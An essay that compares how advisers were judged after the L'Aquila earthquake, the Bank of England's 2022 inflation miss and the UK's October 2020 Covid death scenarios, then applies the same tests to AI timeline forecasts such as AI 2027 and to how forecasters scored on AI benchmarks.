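Intelligence agencies keep most of their estimates secret, so outsiders tend to hear only about failures. Scientists and economists who advise governments publish far more of their work, and the judges and inquiry chairs who later examine it must give reasons for their verdicts. Legal proceedings in Italy took about five years to settle whether scientists had committed manslaughter through advice they gave before an earthquake. The Bank of England underestimated inflation by about eight percentage points and asked an outsider to review its forecasts. British scientists showed a graph on which Covid deaths passed 4,000 a day, and a public inquiry has since examined the advice ministers received.

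### What the people of L'Aquila heard

Early in 2009 a series of small tremors shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a former laboratory technician who claimed to predict earthquakes from radon gas, made alarming statements about them. According to Mirtesen's *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six*, his statements prompted Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, to call a meeting of experts on 31 March. Six days later an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people.

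According to Science Chronicle (2016), the scientists at the meeting raised the possibility of a major earthquake but never called it certain. They estimated that the tremors had not changed the chance of one. Giulio Selvaggi, one of the six scientists later tried, also recalled showing a map on which L'Aquila was purple, the colour for the highest hazard. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Civil Protection, gave the public a much more reassuring message.

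Telling people that the chance of an earthquake has not changed can sound like telling them they are safe, but the two are very different where the chance was already high. A 1995 paper had stated that a major earthquake was certain to strike L'Aquila by 2015. If the experts had accepted that claim and thought each of the roughly 350 remaining weeks equally likely, they would have put the chance for the week after the meeting at about 0.3%. Although that is a weak reason to empty a city for a week, it is a very good reason not to tell people in old stone houses that they have nothing to worry about.

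Some of the confusion may have started at the meeting. Franco Barberi, another of the scientists, asked the others what they thought of an idea then in circulation that small tremors release energy and so make a large earthquake less likely. The prosecutor Romolo Como later told the appeal court that none of them had replied.

### Why the courts separated the scientists from the official

In 2012 a court in L'Aquila convicted the six scientists and De Bernardinis of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Prosecutors argued that residents had died because the reassurance kept them indoors.

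The trial judge, Marco Billi, faulted the scientists for failing to analyse the threat from the tremors properly and for ignoring the 1995 paper. He called their risk analysis "superficial, approximate and generic", according to ScienceAlert. Many scientists complained that the court had punished their colleagues for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do, but Billi said explicitly that this was not the charge. Physics World reports that, in his 943 pages of reasons, he also accused the defendants of taking part uncritically in a "media operation" ordered by Bertolaso.

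Billi's test was a criminal court's version of process accountability, which in principle does not depend on the outcome. But he applied it knowing that an earthquake had come within the period named in the 1995 paper. Fischhoff's students rated facts as more relevant when they supported the ending the students had been given, and a judge reading old seismology papers after a disaster faces the same difficulty. To decide whether ignoring the 1995 paper was negligent, a court would need to know how many similar papers had named a town and a period and been wrong.

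In November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted all six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that they convicted him over 13 deaths and cleared him over 16 others. The judges had not yet published their reasons at the time, but the split would make sense if they had asked whether his words had persuaded each victim to stay at home.

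The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest appeal court, upheld both results on 20 November 2015 (Cartlidge, 2015, *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good*). The court reviews only the legal basis of a verdict, not the facts. According to an account posted by dannyboston (2015), the judges found that De Bernardinis had wrongly reassured the public, but that the scientists had said only that the chance of a major earthquake had not changed, which neither raised undue alarm nor played down the risk.

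So the courts distinguished an uncertain estimate from a message that removed the uncertainty. This distinction is better than Billi's because it can be applied without knowing whether a major earthquake followed. Suppose that one series of tremors in 100 leads to a major earthquake. An official who tells residents each time that they are safe misleads them every time, but will look right in 99 cases, which in practice no prosecutor would investigate.

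Como objected that a complete acquittal put all the blame on De Bernardinis and Civil Protection. He had a point about the silence at the meeting. Experts who hear a doubtful claim and let it pass can expect an official to repeat it, especially if they know he is about to speak to worried people. That seems to me a professional failing rather than manslaughter,

 and the scientists could have avoided it by agreeing on a written sentence for De Bernardinis to read out. Bertolaso, whom prosecutors accused of sending the experts to give false reassurance, was himself cleared of manslaughter, as GSSA reports.

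### How a fan chart shows uncertainty

The Bank of England has a 2% inflation target. Interest rates take a year or more to affect prices, so the nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee set rates based on the inflation they expect. They publish a forecast four times a year, and since the 1990s they have drawn it as a fan chart.

The fan chart shows past inflation as a single line and future inflation as coloured bands. According to Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, actual inflation should fall within the narrow band around the most likely path about 30% of the time, and within the full width of the fan 90% of the time. A fan chart is therefore a set of nested prediction intervals that widen further into the future.

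Staff base the fan's width on the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to those from 2020. The committee can then widen the fan, which it rarely does, or tilt it when members think inflation is more likely to end up above the central path than below it. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) describes the resulting shape as a "two-piece normal" distribution, which joins halves of two bell curves with different widths at the most likely value.

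Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 point on the lower side and 2 points on the upper side. The chance of inflation above 2% is then 2/(1 + 2), or 67%, and the average of the possible outcomes is about 2.8%. An official asked for "the forecast" could truthfully answer either 2% or 2.8%.

### How far inflation left the fan

Inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022 and averaged about 10.8% in the last quarter. The Bank's central forecasts for that quarter changed a lot as it approached.

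| Date of forecast | Central forecast for the last quarter of 2022 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 2.5% | 8.3 points too low |
| November 2021 | 3.4% | 7.4 points too low |
| February 2022 | 5.8% | 5.0 points too low |
| August 2022 | 13.1% | 2.3 points too high |

The first two figures come from the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report November 2021* (2021). The third comes from the economics blog eomics, which notes that it was higher than most other forecasters expected at the time. Russia invaded Ukraine later that February.

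The edges of each fan depended on the committee's settings, but a rough calculation shows how large the miss was. If the November 2021 fan had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points for a year ahead, its 90% band would have run from about 0.9% to 5.9%. Actual inflation was 10.8%, almost five points above the top of that band. If the fan was also a normal distribution, it gave inflation that high a chance of less than one in a million.

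Unlike a value just outside a 90% interval, a miss this large is strong evidence that the interval was too narrow, because the Bank had built it from errors made in years without an energy shock of this size. But for a symmetrical fan around 3.4% to reach 10.8%, it would also have had to stretch down to −4%. A fan that wide would have been nearly useless, because the committee could have used it to justify almost any interest rate.

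The August 2022 forecast missed in the other direction, partly for a different reason. The Bank's rules required it to assume that the government would stick to announced policy, so the forecast included no new help with energy bills, although most people expected some. The University of Liverpool (2023) published a criticism of the fan chart for giving a 50% chance that inflation would be higher than 13.1%. That part of the criticism is unfair, because any median forecast gives a 50% chance of a higher outcome. The Bank's main problem was that it had published a figure its own committee may not have believed.

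### Bernanke's verdict

In November 2023 a House of Lords committee said the Bank of England had relied too heavily on "inadequate forecasting models", according to the Jersey Evening Post. By then the Bank's directors had asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. They wanted advice for the future rather than a judgement on past decisions, but he also examined the Bank's forecasting record.

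Bernanke compared the Bank's forecasts since 2015 with those of six other central banks and of private forecasters in Britain. All became much less accurate after 2020, and the Bank was "in the middle of the pack". He concluded that unusually large errors were "probably inevitable" and found little reason to single out the Bank. Comparing forecasters who faced similar shocks is a sensible guard against outcome bias, because it distinguishes poor forecasting from a period that was hard to forecast.

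It cannot detect a mistake that they all made. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025), in *How the Bank of England could have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation*, argue that the Bank was also slow to react. Its forecasts for the next quarter kept missing in the same direction, so it should have realised that something had shifted. If such errors are independent and equally likely to fall on either side, five in a row will all have the same sign only one time in 16. Bernanke also says that repeated misses in one direction are an especially strong signal to rethink. But Castle and colleagues designed their remedy after seeing the data, so it is uncertain how well it would have worked at the time.

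Bernanke was harsher about the Bank's methods. He found outdated software, a main economic model with "significant shortcomings", and a habit of making small changes to the previous forecast when the economy might have changed more fundamentally.

He also recommended abolishing the fan charts because of how the committee drew them and how few people used them, not because of the forecast miss in 2022. Members adjusted the width and tilt with little or no data to support their choices, which gave "a false sense of precision". They drew separate fans for inflation, growth and unemployment, even though a change in one should alter the others. Most of the journalists and investors he interviewed thought the charts did little to communicate uncertainty. He proposed replacing them with a plain record of past errors, a description of the main risks in words, and alternative scenarios.

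Phrases that replace the charts, such as "considerable upside risk", can be as vague as the Joint Chiefs' "fair chance", and nobody can score them. eomics accepts some of Bernanke's criticism but argues that eliminating the charts may go too far, because they are a useful way to convey the risks around a central forecast.

### What the Bank has changed

The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations on the day he published them, and agreed that fan charts had not worked well with the public. It has since begun to publish detailed assessments of its own errors. The first, the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), attributes about half of the peak inflation error to energy prices that rose after the forecasts, and most of the rest to other global factors. Bank staff found that their forecasts over the past decade were at least as accurate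 as the average outside forecaster's. But they also found that their inflation forecasts after 2022 were repeatedly too low, which outside shocks could not fully explain, and that they had overpredicted unemployment since 2015.

The central forecast has changed too. It used to represent the committee's "best collective judgement", although former member Michael Saunders told Reuters that members sometimes disagreed with it (*Bank of England forecasts in the dock as Bernanke verdict looms*). It is now a baseline that a majority considers reasonable.

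In April 2026 the committee went further and published three scenarios with no central forecast because of the uncertainty caused by the Iran war, as Reuters (2026) reported. In the mildest scenario, inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% at the end of the year. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* (2026) refers to a central projection alongside the scenarios, which suggests that the omission was temporary.

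Scenarios can show a decision maker what to watch for, and they avoid implying that one path is likely when nobody knows. But unless the committee says how probable each scenario is, nobody can be proved wrong even if inflation follows none of them. The public may also not treat them as scenarios, as happened in Britain in the autumn of 2020.

### The graph that reached 4,000 deaths a day

At a press conference on 31 October 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a second lockdown for England. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, showed a graph of possible daily deaths over the winter. It had four curves from different academic groups, and the highest passed 4,000. Deaths in the spring had peaked at just over 1,000 a day.

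The *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference CSA 31 October 2020* (2020) are labelled "THESE ARE SCENARIOS - NOT PREDICTIONS OR FORECASTS". A scenario is what would follow from certain assumptions, whether or not anyone expects them to hold, while a forecast is what someone expects to happen, taking everything into account. The curves on the slides were based on "no changes in policy or behaviour", and the lockdown announced that evening was a change in policy.

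The two can differ greatly. Suppose there was a 10% chance that neither the government nor the public would change course, and a 25% chance that the highest curve was right if neither did. The chance of reaching 4,000 deaths a day by that route would then be 10% × 25%, or 2.5%. An adviser could honestly show the scenario while thinking it very unlikely.

The lockdown also made the winter peaks impossible to check. The start of each curve was easier to check, because the models were already about three weeks old. Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, used software to read the values for 1 November off the graph. Actual deaths were averaging just over 200 a day at that time. Reaction's *What’s all the fuss about?* gives the peaks of the three lower curves.

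| Modelling group | Deaths a day on 1 November | Peak deaths a day in winter |
|---|---|---|
| Public Health England and Cambridge | 1,000 | Over 4,000 |
| Imperial College London | 486 | 2,700 |
| London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine | 266 | 2,000 |
| Warwick | 234 | 1,900 |

The highest curve was already about five times too high. New restrictions in October cannot explain much of that gap, because people who die of Covid usually caught it weeks earlier. But the two best-fitting curves still peaked at nearly twice the spring level, so the graph would have been alarming even without the 4,000 figure.

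Despite the error, there was still evidence of danger. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2020) said that hospital admissions were doubling every 17 days. If deaths had grown at the same rate from 200 a day, they would have passed the spring peak around 10 December and reached 4,000 a day in mid-January. Growth would probably have slowed before then as people became more careful. Still, the inflated starting point affected the estimate of when the situation would become desperate more than it affected the case for acting.

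### Why people read it as a forecast

The setting made it easy to read the graph as a forecast. Vallance showed it while the prime minister was explaining why the country had to lock down, so viewers would naturally infer that it showed what the lockdown would prevent. The curves had dates and numbers but no probabilities. Clark complained in *The problem with Downing Street's Covid projections* that the graph did not even give the source of the 4,000 figure. Even the BBC's report, *Covid*, called the highest curve a "forecast".

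The official terms were also confusing. Defending the graph a few days later, Vallance said that scenarios rested on assumptions and described a "reasonable worst case" as something that could reasonably happen if things went in a certain direction, according to nowmynews' *UK records 125 fewer coronavirus cases* (2020). But SAGE, the committee of scientists advising the government, already had a reasonable worst case of 800 deaths a day for the winter. The graph's figure was five times that, so a minister could easily have come away with two different worst cases.

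The next two slides made matters worse because they did contain projections, for hospital admissions and deaths over the following six weeks. Officials soon found an error in the ranges and cut the upper figures by a third. City A.M.'s *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown* called the corrected upper figure, 1,010 deaths a day by 8 December, the "worst-case scenario". The correction notice described the ranges as interquartile ranges, which contain only the middle half of the possible outcomes. If that is what the slide showed, the modellers thought there was a one-in-four chance that deaths would exceed that figure.

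People mistakenly thought the correction applied to the 4,000 graph. In the House of Lords on 9 November, Lord Lamont asked why that graph had been modified if there was nothing wrong with showing it (Parallel Parliament, 2020).

The UK Statistics Authority, the official watchdog, criticised the government for a lack of transparency about its data and how it had made its predictions. Transparency was a fairer test than whether 4,000 people a day died. Vallance's team could have made its argument with newer projections, which still showed the second wave exceeding the first. It exposed itself to a charge of exaggeration by adding an older, weaker one. That projection's label was accurate, but a caveat on a crowded slide is easier to miss than the spoken one that preserved some trust in the vaccine trial.

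### What the Covid Inquiry found

Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published her report on government decision-making in November 2025. In passages quoted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), she found little evidence that decision makers in any of the four nations received substantial economic modelling. This made it harder for them to weigh one kind of harm against another. Her findings suggest that ministers could see several curves for deaths but had no comparable range for the economic damage a lockdown might do.

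Advice on economic and social effects also reached ministers by a much less transparent route than scientific advice. Politicians kept telling the public that they were "following the science". Hallett concluded that this gave the misleading impression that SAGE's advice alone decided policy, and that it may have contributed to the threats and abuse some experts suffered. In L'Aquila an official had replaced the scientists' uncertainty with his own reassurance, whereas British politicians made scientists appear responsible for choices that also depended on values and economics. The British scientists then received some of the blame for those choices.

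Hallett's overall verdict on the response was "too little, too late". Dunton (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, reports her finding that all four governments failed to appreciate the scale of the threat in early 2020, and that their slowness could have led to more than 20,000 deaths. That figure is itself a kind of scenario, since nobody can observe what an earlier lockdown would have done. Hallett judged with hindsight, and she acknowledged that ministers often had no right answer available. Her verdict also seems at odds with the complaints of October 2020, when critics accused advisers of frightening the country, because she mainly faulted governments for not being alarmed soon enough. Both criticisms can be right, since the spring response could have been too slow even if a graph shown in the autumn was exaggerated.

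### Accuracy, care and clarity

The people who judged these advisers relied on three tests, and an adviser could pass one while failing another.

| Case | Accuracy | Care in method | Clarity to the person deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| L'Aquila | The trial judge said he did not apply it | He convicted the scientists on it, and the appeal judges acquitted them | The official's reassurance led to the only lasting conviction |
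| Bank of England | Bernanke found it about average among its peers | He found outdated software and models | He found that fan charts conveyed little to the public |
| Covid scenarios | The highest curve was five times too high within weeks | The graph was old when shown | The statistics watchdog wanted clearer sources and methods |

Accuracy is the most objective test, but applying it requires a long forecasting record or rivals who forecast the same events. The Bank had both. Accuracy can't be judged from a single earthquake with no rival forecasts, and a scenario whose assumptions no longer hold can be checked only for its first few weeks.

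Courts and inquiries are drawn to judging advisers on the care they took in their methods, because this can be done after a single case. But hindsight distorts this kind of judgment the most, since almost any analysis leaves out some paper or model that can look important after a disaster. Bernanke reduced this risk by examining how the Bank worked in general, including during a forecast round he attended, instead of searching for the warning it had missed.

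How clear an estimate is depends on who is deciding. The Monetary Policy Committee helps to write the forecasts it uses, so its members could understand a fan chart that newspaper readers ignored. In L'Aquila the people deciding were residents choosing where to sleep, and they heard the estimate only through an official. Advisers can test clarity beforehand by showing a draft to a few people like those who will act on it and asking what chance they think it describes. If several readers of the October slide had answered "4,000 deaths a day, probably", Vallance's team would have known that people were misunderstanding the slide despite its label.

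## How AI timeline forecasts were judged when progress surprised people

Forecasts about artificial intelligence often give dates or benchmark scores that can eventually be checked. So far, forecasters who answered short-range questions have mostly expected too little progress, while the best-known fast scenario predicted somewhat too much. In August 2025 two White House advisers declared the fast forecasts wrong, although none of the forecasts' main dates had arrived.

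### What the AI 2027 forecasters estimated

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the story, said the group knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied the story, estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The estimate assumed no catastrophe and no deliberate slowdown.

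| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Three forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

The intervals are wide because small changes in the assumptions move the date by years. One method extrapolates the time horizon, a measure used by METR, a group that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. In early 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and Lifland and Jurkovic thought this time horizon was doubling every 4.5 months.

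They disagreed about how long the tasks had to become. Lifland's central guess was 10 years on METR's tests, and Jurkovic's was six weeks. At 2,000 working hours a year, going from 15 minutes to 10 years takes about 16 doublings, or 73 months, which ends in spring 2031. Going to six weeks takes about 10 doublings and ends in late 2028. Both forecasters also thought there was a 40% to 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. In that case Lifland's 16 doublings would take only 37 months and end in spring 2028. (The full model also allows for other factors, such as the time needed to make the system cheap.)

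Lifland and Jurkovic later reported a programming error that had made one model's median about nine months too early. Lifland had already placed his own median later than the models' results, in case the models were wrong.

### How the estimates moved

The authors also forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the median forecasts that Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, made up to January 2026.

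| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). New models had kept METR's time horizon growing quickly, and coding agents had become much more useful. The two forecasters' medians have moved more over a longer period. Kokotajlo's was around 2070 in 2018 and 2030 by late 2020, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

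The test described earlier for estimates that change suggests that at least the recent revisions are too small for a minister to conclude that the forecasters don't know what they are doing. A median of December 2030 means a 50% chance of AGI by then. Suppose Kokotajlo had put that chance at 65% in April 2025 and at 60% in April 2026. His estimate would have gone from 65% to 50% to 60%, and the squared changes would add up to 0.15² + 0.10², or about 0.03. A calibrated forecaster who starts at 65% should expect a total of 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23, by the time the outcome is known.

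### A likely year reported as a deadline

Much of the press coverage treated 2027 as the year the authors had predicted. It was the single year Kokotajlo thought most likely, but his median at publication was 2028. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by another co-author, suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario" and admitted that changing the year would have been annoying.

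When the group published a new model, news outlets compared its results with the old modal year. TechCentral.ie reported that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", and superintelligence in 2034. The AI Futures Project objected that several outlets had compared a mode with a different kind of figure and had attributed results based on Lifland's assumptions to Kokotajlo.

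The example below shows how much this loses. Its probabilities are invented, but they fit Lifland's published median of 2030 and his interval from 2026 to after 2050.

| Superhuman coder arrives | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 12% | 12% |
| 2027 | 14% | 26% |
| 2028 | 10% | 36% |
| 2029 | 8% | 44% |
| 2030 | 7% | 51% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 15% | 66% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 17% | 83% |
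| After 2050 or never | 17% | 100% |

The most likely single year for a superhuman coder to arrive is 2027, but there is a 74% chance that none will have arrived by the end of that year. A minister who dismissed the forecaster in January 2028 because none had arrived would be reacting to the outcome the forecaster had considered more likely. Treating 2027 as a deadline also hides a 12% chance of arrival before 2027, which matters to anyone who has to prepare, and a 34% chance of arrival after 2035.

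If a newspaper reports a forecast's mode of 2027 one year and its median of 2030 the next, readers will see a three-year delay even if the forecast hasn't changed. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later by more than two years, but the coverage exaggerated the delay.

Reporting the median as a deadline would also cause trouble. If 2027 ends without a superhuman coder, the forecaster should remove the 26% probability given to dates up to then and scale up the remaining probabilities in proportion. That alone moves the median from 2030 to the end of 2034, which looks like an excuse to someone who remembers only "2030".

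The authors share the blame for the confusion because they put a year in the title and, as they concede, did not report their old medians prominently. As with the Covid graph, the caveats were accurate but easy to miss. The group's next essay, *AI 2040*, also has a year in its title, but it proposes delaying superintelligence until that year (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

### How the near-term predictions scored

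AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June, but OpenAI did not reach that valuation until October. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

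AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. The group had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the improvement may come from leaving out misses. It also admitted that public concern about AI had grown much less than it predicted, at least on the survey it had chosen, and that China had apparently not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described. The group deserves credit for publishing these failures, but an outside grader would be more convincing.

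Other forecasters underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity, along with short-range questions that could test their accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 of 172 questions to have known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the advances AI later made.

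| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

By Bayes' rule, the Olympiad result alone favours the experts over the superforecasters by almost 4 to 1. All four outcomes depended on language models improving faster than expected, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Multiplying their ratios, which gives about 65 to 1, would therefore overstate the evidence.

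Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

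A later survey asked 421 people, mostly followers of the website AI Digest, to forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the actual outcomes.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
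| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Even this enthusiastic group underestimated revenue by almost half. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so a year of results gave little reason to prefer either view. These scores compare median forecasts with outcomes, so they don't show whether the forecasters' ranges were too narrow.

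*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and others, as well as the general public, which should eventually provide a longer record. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems.

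No scores for LEAP's forecasters seem to have been published by December 2026, and many of its questions are about 2030 or 2040. The panel's forecasts do show that a median can leave out large differences between forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts for coding benchmarks were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on one very hard coding test by 2030.

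### The verdicts of August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model felt like an expert with a doctorate in every subject. Many users were disappointed. David Sacks, President Donald Trump's adviser on AI, then said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, said the idea of imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes both, along with Kokotajlo's description of their posts as "deranged and/or dishonest".

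Few of the relevant forecasts had come due.

| Forecast | Position at the end of August 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI 2027: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Failed (too fast) |
| AI 2027: leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | Failed (too fast) |
| Superforecasters: 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by July 2025 | The unlikely event had happened (too slow) |
| AI 2027: superhuman coders in March 2027 | Not due |
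| Median dates of 2028, 2030 and 2033 for superhuman coders | Not due |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" by early 2027 | Not due |

Anthropic's prediction was a better target for criticism than the AI 2027 medians because it was bolder. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gave it about a 6% chance of coming true, which is a reason to doubt the prediction but doesn't prove that it has failed.

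The lack of a superhuman coder in August 2025 was very weak evidence against the AI 2027 forecasters. Lifland's and Jurkovic's intervals both began in 2026, so if they left equal chances at each end, they gave at least a 90% chance that no superhuman coder would arrive before then. If a minister was 80% sure of the forecasters' view, and the rival view ruled out arrival in 2025, reaching the end of the year without one should lower the minister's confidence in the forecasters to about 78%.

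Sacks had better grounds for some of his other claims. According to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, he argued that no company had pulled away from the rest and the top models were clustering around similar scores. The AI Futures Project later agreed that the race was closer than it had predicted. In the scenario, the leader's rivals were three to nine months behind, but the group estimated the real gap among the top American companies at two months or less. Sacks also said that people still had to prompt models heavily and check their work, which was a fair description of AI at the time.

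The two advisers were also right about the direction of the evidence. Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 that month, and most of the AI safety researchers and advocates interviewed for Obsolete's article said their expected dates had moved slightly later over the past year. But the advisers were wrong to treat a delay of a year or two as a refutation.

### What happened to the benchmarks

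Progress on hard mathematics soon surprised people in the other direction. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

The early and late scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that a June 2026 revision corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. Before then, some correct answers may have been marked wrong. But 31 problems needed no correction, and a score of 5% in 2025 meant solving only two or three problems, so the errors can explain only a small part of the rise. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, also had access to 28 of the original 48 problems. GPT-5 Pro could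 still solve problems OpenAI hadn't seen, since five of the eight it solved in at least one attempt were among the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld.

Forecasters had not expected such a large jump. At one point, the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* showed a 4% chance that the best score would reach 90% or more by the end of 2026, and a 57% chance that it would be between 60% and 80%. One such miss does not show that the traders were careless, just as one coup does not discredit an adviser who had given it a 10% chance.

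Benchmark results also depend on the testing conditions. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning test. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports a much lower score under the standard setup. Forecasters should specify which version of a benchmark and which setup will count.

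The mathematics results contradict the view that GPT-5 was a sign that progress had stalled. They don't show whether AGI was imminent in 2025, because a system can excel at problems with checkable answers without being able to do every expert's job.

### Who changed their minds

Sacks does not appear to have withdrawn his verdict. In January 2026 he was still warning that a "fit of pessimism" could lose America the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). Neither he nor Krishnan seems to have publicly offered a later reassessment. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios, but that doesn't show whether he believed its dates.

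Some forecasters who had expected a longer wait shortened their timelines. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), written by a sceptical forecaster who had worked on the original estimates, moved its forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031. The author had found the scenario far-fetched in 2025, but now thought that several of its details, such as AI systems becoming capable hackers, had come uncomfortably close to reality.

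The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his view more sharply. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* reports that in November he predicted AI would be as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* quotes him as saying that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics.

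The AI Futures Project shortened its estimates again that month, after METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi welcomed the changes but complained that many people should have made them months earlier, since the companies had already described their internal progress. TheZvi also warned against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. These changes are revisions to forecasts, not outcomes, so they don't show that the earlier dates were right.

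Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, still thinks the fast forecasts were badly wrong. *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* reproduces his argument from summer 2025 that AGI within two or three years did not "pass the sniff test". Language models still made things up, reasoned unreliably and broke the rules of chess, and he thought researchers were very unlikely to solve all these problems in 24 to 36 months. He pointed to driverless cars, which worked in easy conditions years before they could cope with difficult ones.

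Marcus saw no evidence that AI could outcompete human scientists except in menial work. That claim looks weaker now, because by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The deadline for his main prediction, 36 months from summer 2025, does not arrive until mid-2028. He also argues that exaggerated forecasts enriched AI companies and could, like repeated false alarms, leave people unwilling to listen when real AGI approaches.

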